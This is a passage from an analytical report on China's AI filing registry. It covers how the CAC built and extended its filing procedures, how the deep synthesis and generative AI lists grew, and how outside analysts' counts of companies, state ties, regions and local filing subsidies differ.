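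### Regulatory scaffolding

The CAC could add a tougher procedure so quickly because it already had a registry, a form and a group of companies used to filing. Sheehan calls this "regulatory scaffolding" in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023), which observes that all three of China's early AI regulations, including the draft on generative AI, required developers to file with the registry. As Pi and colleagues explain the idea, regulators build a reusable structure, add new requirements to it over time and gain know-how as they go. According to a later Carnegie Endowment paper on the cycles of Chinese AI policy, CAC staff gained practice in dealing with AI companies through the first two sets of rules, and learned which information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible.

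The June 2023 list fits this account well. The CAC took a procedure written for news feeds and shopping recommendations, added a separate track for technical supporters, and had a register of generative AI before it finished its rules on generative AI. But "scaffolding" suggests more planning than Bit Wise's lawyers saw. They described procedures that officials had barely formalised and changed so often that one company's experience was a poor guide to the next one's. The CAC also kept the old filing when it created the new one, so many companies now do both.

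The Deep Synthesis Provisions had required labels since January 2023. The CAC and three other agencies later issued rules on labelling AI-generated content that took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. Regulators then added the labelling requirements to the existing filing procedures, as Pi and colleagues note, which let them check labels through the filing.

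The next addition concerned AI companions. On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on human-like interactive services, which it defined as products that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. Comments were open until 25 January 2026. Pi and colleagues, writing that month, noted that the draft again emphasised registration. Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026) reported that the CAC and four other departments released the final version on 10 April 2026. It came into force on 15 July. The final rules apply to "sustained" emotional interaction, a word missing from the draft's definition, which should exclude chatbots that are merely friendly. Providers face requirements for safety assessments and measures against addiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion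 and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

The CAC has also talked about making the large-model filing lighter. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize" the process and cut companies' costs. One of Bit Wise's lawyers had heard that the agency could not keep up with the volume and was considering full review for high-risk models only. The ordinary algorithm filing has changed less. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an April 2026 guide to Chinese AI rules by 解, 任 and 周, still listed it as a duty of both deep synthesis service providers and technical supporters.

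## What have outside analysts learned from the registry as it grew?

The CAC's first list of deep synthesis algorithms had 41 entries in June 2023. The seventh had 487 in August 2024, and by April 2025 the lists together held 3,234 records. Outside analysts have since compiled them into datasets to find out who is building generative AI in China, where, and for which customers. They agree that the companies are numerous, mostly private and clustered in a few rich provinces, but they rank different companies first, largely because they count in different ways.

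### From 41 entries to several thousand

The South China Morning Post reported the sizes of most of the early lists. With the 110 entries of September 2023, and the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, the growth looks like this (a further list came out in January 2024):

| Date of list | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| 20 June 2023 | 41 |
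| 1 September 2023 | 110 |
| 18 February 2024 | 266 |
| 11 April 2024 | 394 |
| 12 June 2024 | 492 |
| 5 August 2024 | 487 |

Twelve more lists followed, the latest on 30 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert gives their dates but not their sizes, so the current total can only be estimated. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries in the registry up to November 2025, about 87 per cent of them generative, which makes roughly 5,080 deep synthesis algorithms. The four lists published between April and November 2025 must have added about 1,850 of these, or some 460 each. If the five lists since then have been about as long, the total passed 7,000 by the end of October 2026. This estimate would be too high if several of those five lists were short.

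The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes a running total for the separate generative AI service filing. According to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), companies had filed 1,245 services by 31 October 2026 and registered another 955 applications through the lighter process. Companies made 133 of the filings in September and October, including three for services that run on phones and one for a service that simulates a human companion. These figures don't include the deep synthesis lists, although many of the same companies appear in both.

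### What each study counted

For Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* (2025), Kendra Schaefer combined the CAC's records of deep synthesis algorithms and generative AI services in one spreadsheet, which she also released for other researchers. In April 2025 it had 3,739 records, 3,234 for deep synthesis and 505 for generative AI services. Schaefer added information that the CAC does not publish, such as whether each owner had ties to the state and which industry the tool served. She looked for state ties by running automated queries against Chinese state databases, and checked a sample of the results. She had DeepSeek's model assign each record to one industry, and reviewed 500 of its choices.

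Schaefer calls her findings preliminary, and they contain slips. For example, she credits China's three state-owned telecoms companies with a total of 75 filings, but her figures for each (41, 38 and 6) add up to 85.

In *China's AI Landscape*, an article for ChinaTalk, Qian built partly on Schaefer's file and extended the data to November 2025, when there were more than 6,000 records. Qian used the generative AI service records to see who had built or deployed models, and the deep synthesis records to look more closely at what the leading developers were making. Pi and colleagues used data up to the same month but combined a different set of lists.

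| | Schaefer | Qian | Pi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | April 2025 | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Records | 3,739 | Over 6,000 | 5,822 |
| Deep synthesis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI services | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| Recommendation algorithms | No | No | Yes |

The totals are reasonably consistent. Subtracting the 5,080 deep synthesis algorithms from Qian's total leaves at least 900 generative AI records. That is plausible if the counts for that category, 505 in April 2025 and 2,200 by October 2026, both include the lighter registrations.

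Schaefer wrote that her 3,739 records meant about that many generative tools "operating in China", though she warned of a few duplicates. But she also lists two filing numbers, one from each procedure, for a single large model, PengCheng Mind, and any other model that went through both would also appear twice. Closed services may also inflate the count, because adding up lists of new filings gives the number of algorithms the CAC has ever accepted, and neither Schaefer nor Qian describes removing the cancelled ones.

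### Private companies and the state

About 834 of the records in Schaefer's spreadsheet, or 22 per cent, belong to organisations with ties to the state. Her broad definition covers wholly state-owned companies, state research institutes, university companies and state media, as well as private firms in which a state investment fund holds a stake, sometimes a small one. But she classed Huawei and ByteDance as private and expected many readers to object. Classifying organisations differently could raise or lower the share a fair amount, even with the same data.

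State-linked organisations made a larger share of the filings in regions that had few. Three of Inner Mongolia's five filings came from state-owned or state-funded enterprises, and four of Jilin's seven came from state-linked bodies. Schaefer guessed that only organisations with government money could afford such projects there, or had a reason to start them without an obvious market.

Qian also found that private companies had dominated both building and deploying models since 2023. State bodies mostly filed tools for particular jobs, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineers, seven customer-service assistants from state-controlled banks and five medical assistants from public hospitals. Qian cited this as evidence against the common view that China is making a government-backed sprint towards artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual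 work.

The filings are good evidence that private firms build most of the models. They are weaker evidence about who directs the work, because a government can steer private firms through grants, cheap computing and regulation, none of which the lists record. Qian's article attributes such steering mainly to local governments competing with one another, citing subsidies that Qian had to find outside the registry.

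Schaefer also tried to identify the more advanced developers. She reasoned that a company doing serious development would probably sell access to its technology, while one with only a consumer app was more likely to be using another company's. She found 1,104 records for tools aimed at other businesses, filed by about 650 companies by her estimate. This is a sensible first filter, but knowing who buys a tool doesn't establish how good it is. Schaefer herself suspected that most of the 971 records containing "large model" were for lightly adapted copies of models such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama.

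The 1,104 figure is also hard to reconcile with later data. Pi and colleagues put technical supporters at 20 per cent of all entries in November 2025, or about 1,160. That would mean almost no growth in seven months, while total deep synthesis filings rose by more than half. The most likely explanation is that Schaefer's figure includes some of the generative AI service records, which Pi and colleagues seem to have left out.

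### Alibaba first, or Tencent

Schaefer's ranking puts Alibaba at the top with 66 filings, followed by Tencent with 52. Pi and colleagues have Tencent first with 33, and Alibaba is not in their top five at all:

| Company | Schaefer, April 2025 | Pi and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (with its affiliate Ant) | 66 | Not in top five |
| Tencent | 52 | 33 |
| Baidu | 24 | 19 |
| ByteDance | 20 | 23 |
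| SenseTime | 19 | 16 |

Alibaba drops out because Schaefer grouped subsidiaries under their parent, whereas Pi and colleagues counted each registering entity separately. Schaefer's examples include six filings from the Alibaba group. DAMO Academy made two, for a general-purpose model and a generator of dance videos, and Tmall, DingTalk, the logistics company Cainiao and the food-delivery service Ele.me made one each. Schaefer's method counts all six as Alibaba's, but when registrants are counted separately, a rival with three filings under a single name would rank above all five of these entities.

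Xiaobing, a chatbot company that began inside Microsoft, ranked fifth in Pi and colleagues' list, with 14 filings. If the researchers counted Alibaba's companies separately, no single Alibaba company can have had more than 14, though the group may have had more in total.

Grouping does not explain every difference. ByteDance has three more filings in the count by entity, where one would expect fewer. Pi and colleagues' data extend seven months later and include recommendation algorithms, which are central to ByteDance's business. Either difference could account for the extra filings. Pi and colleagues do not explain how they matched company names, so their count of 33 for Tencent may already combine several Tencent companies.

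A company's count can depend more on which lists an analyst uses than on how the analyst treats subsidiaries. Qian credits the state-owned operator China Mobile with three models, while Schaefer credits it with 41 filings. Qian's figure appears to come from the generative AI service records alone. Schaefer's also covers deep synthesis, where China Mobile had filed algorithms including ringtone generators and smart-home assistants. A reader who saw only Qian's figure would underestimate how active China Mobile was, and one who saw only Schaefer's would overestimate how many substantial models it had.

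Counting by entity also affects the best-known finding of Pi and colleagues, that 76 per cent of the 3,787 entities had filed only one algorithm. They concluded that most participants were small. Many surely are, but Cainiao, which belongs to one of China's largest companies, would look just as small in such a count if it had filed only once. Pi and colleagues also describe repeat filings as concentrated among a few technology leaders, but by their own figures that concentration looks slight. The top five made 105 filings, under 2 per cent of the total, while single filers made about half.

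### DeepSeek before it was famous

Schaefer counts three filings by DeepSeek, the start-up whose R1 model surprised foreign observers in January 2025, while Pi and colleagues count two. New filings can't explain the difference, because the later count is lower. The difference probably comes, again, from the choice of lists. Qian notes that DeepSeek's models share a single entry among the generative AI services, and adding that entry to two algorithm filings would give three. A duplicate in Schaefer's data would produce the same difference, and the published totals can't rule that out.

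Pi and colleagues traced DeepSeek's first appearance to the June 2024 list, seven months before R1 came out. The public list showed the company's name, a filing number and a stated purpose at a time when few people abroad had heard of it. Most countries have no such public record.

But nothing in DeepSeek's row would have distinguished it from the other 491 entries on the same list. The number of filings would not have singled it out either. By April 2025, Schaefer had counted 37 for NetEase, a games and internet company that, as far as she knew, was doing nothing especially revolutionary in AI, and three each for DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. Large companies file more because they have more apps and subsidiaries.

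The registry also omits most of what made DeepSeek famous, because its entries cover model families rather than versions. Qian found that only a few developers had refiled for updates, in 2022 and 2023. R1 and the later V3.1 and V3.2 models have no entries of their own. New filings from the leading developers slowed in 2025, even as those developers rapidly released improved models. Qian read the slowdown as consolidation, with companies improving the models they already had. That is probably right, but the evidence for it comes from product announcements, and someone with only the registry might have concluded that Chinese AI was stalling.

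Another difficulty is the delay between applying and appearing on a list, which Qian put at two to five months, with wide variation. In the records, deployments of existing models jumped about three months after R1's release, and new models jumped after about six. Given the delay, many companies that wanted to use an existing model must have applied within weeks of the release. A chart of uncorrected publication dates would put the rush in the spring.

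The registry covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, so it also leaves out military research, tools that companies use only internally, systems built for a single business client, and anything Chinese companies run abroad. Because rejections are not published, nobody can tell from the lists whether small companies fail more often than Tencent.

### Subsidies for filing

Schaefer found that almost 80 per cent of filings came from five regions: Beijing (1,060), Guangdong (735), Shanghai (616), Zhejiang (381) and Jiangsu (186). Qian, using later data, put their share at over 80 per cent.

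Most of this is unsurprising, since China's technology companies have their offices in these places. Qian argues that local governments add to it by paying for filings. Dozens of cities in the five provinces offer a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for a foundation model trained on more than ten billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Some governments also offer vouchers for computing time. For comparison, the start-up MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model, less than the top reward for a single filing.

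Sums like these could influence where a company registers and whether it files a marginal product at all. Qian suspects that some entries are little more than "geographic arbitrage", and notes that local officials then cite the number of models filed in their area as a measure of innovation. If so, that number partly reflects the officials' own spending.

The size of the effect is unclear. The richest provinces have the most technology companies and can also afford the largest rewards, so they would probably rank highest even without subsidies. A better test would compare the change in filings after one city introduced a reward with the change over the same period in a similar city that had none. Qian did not attempt this comparison, though the data for it may already exist, because deep synthesis filing numbers appear to begin with a code for the district where the company registered.

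### Britain's register and the case for a rough map

Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese registry with Britain's register of algorithms in government, which is far smaller. The British register had fewer than ten entries in 2022, when taking part was voluntary, and about eighty by 2025, after the government made it compulsory for central departments. Its entries are fuller than China's, and visitors can search them, subscribe to updates and send in comments.

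In Britain, departments write their own entries, no outside official reviews them, and a department that fails to register a tool can keep using it. A House of Lords committee said in 2022 that the register would need regular reviews and some penalty for missing or incomplete entries to stay reliable. For example, the police had put their project for a tool to grade the risk of domestic abuse on hold, but the tool's entry did not mention this, and Pi and colleagues knew of it only from other sources.

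The two systems therefore have nearly opposite weaknesses. The British public can read the claims even though no official has verified them, while in China the claims are hidden from the public but may have been verified by officials.

Pi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a register full of poor entries can be useful in bulk. A single row in a CAC list is nearly worthless for judging an algorithm, but it records which company filed what kind of algorithm, and by what date. Several thousand such rows show where the companies were, that filings surged from mid-2023, and that generative AI accounted for nearly all of the surge. These totals can help regulators spot trends and outsiders study the market.

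The argument holds as long as the errors are random. If Schaefer's software misclassified some education tools as health tools and some health tools as education tools, the mistakes would largely cancel out over 3,739 records. The effects of subsidies do not cancel out, because they all increase the number of filings, and they increase it most in the places that already have the most filings. A longer list also won't make up for the absence of military systems or new model versions. The registry is a fair guide to how many companies offer generative AI to the Chinese public and roughly when they started, but a poor guide to which of them do it well.

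Even a rough map of this kind is unusual. At the end of 2025, when Pi and colleagues were writing, Europe had no register of private-sector AI systems, although the European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk ones.
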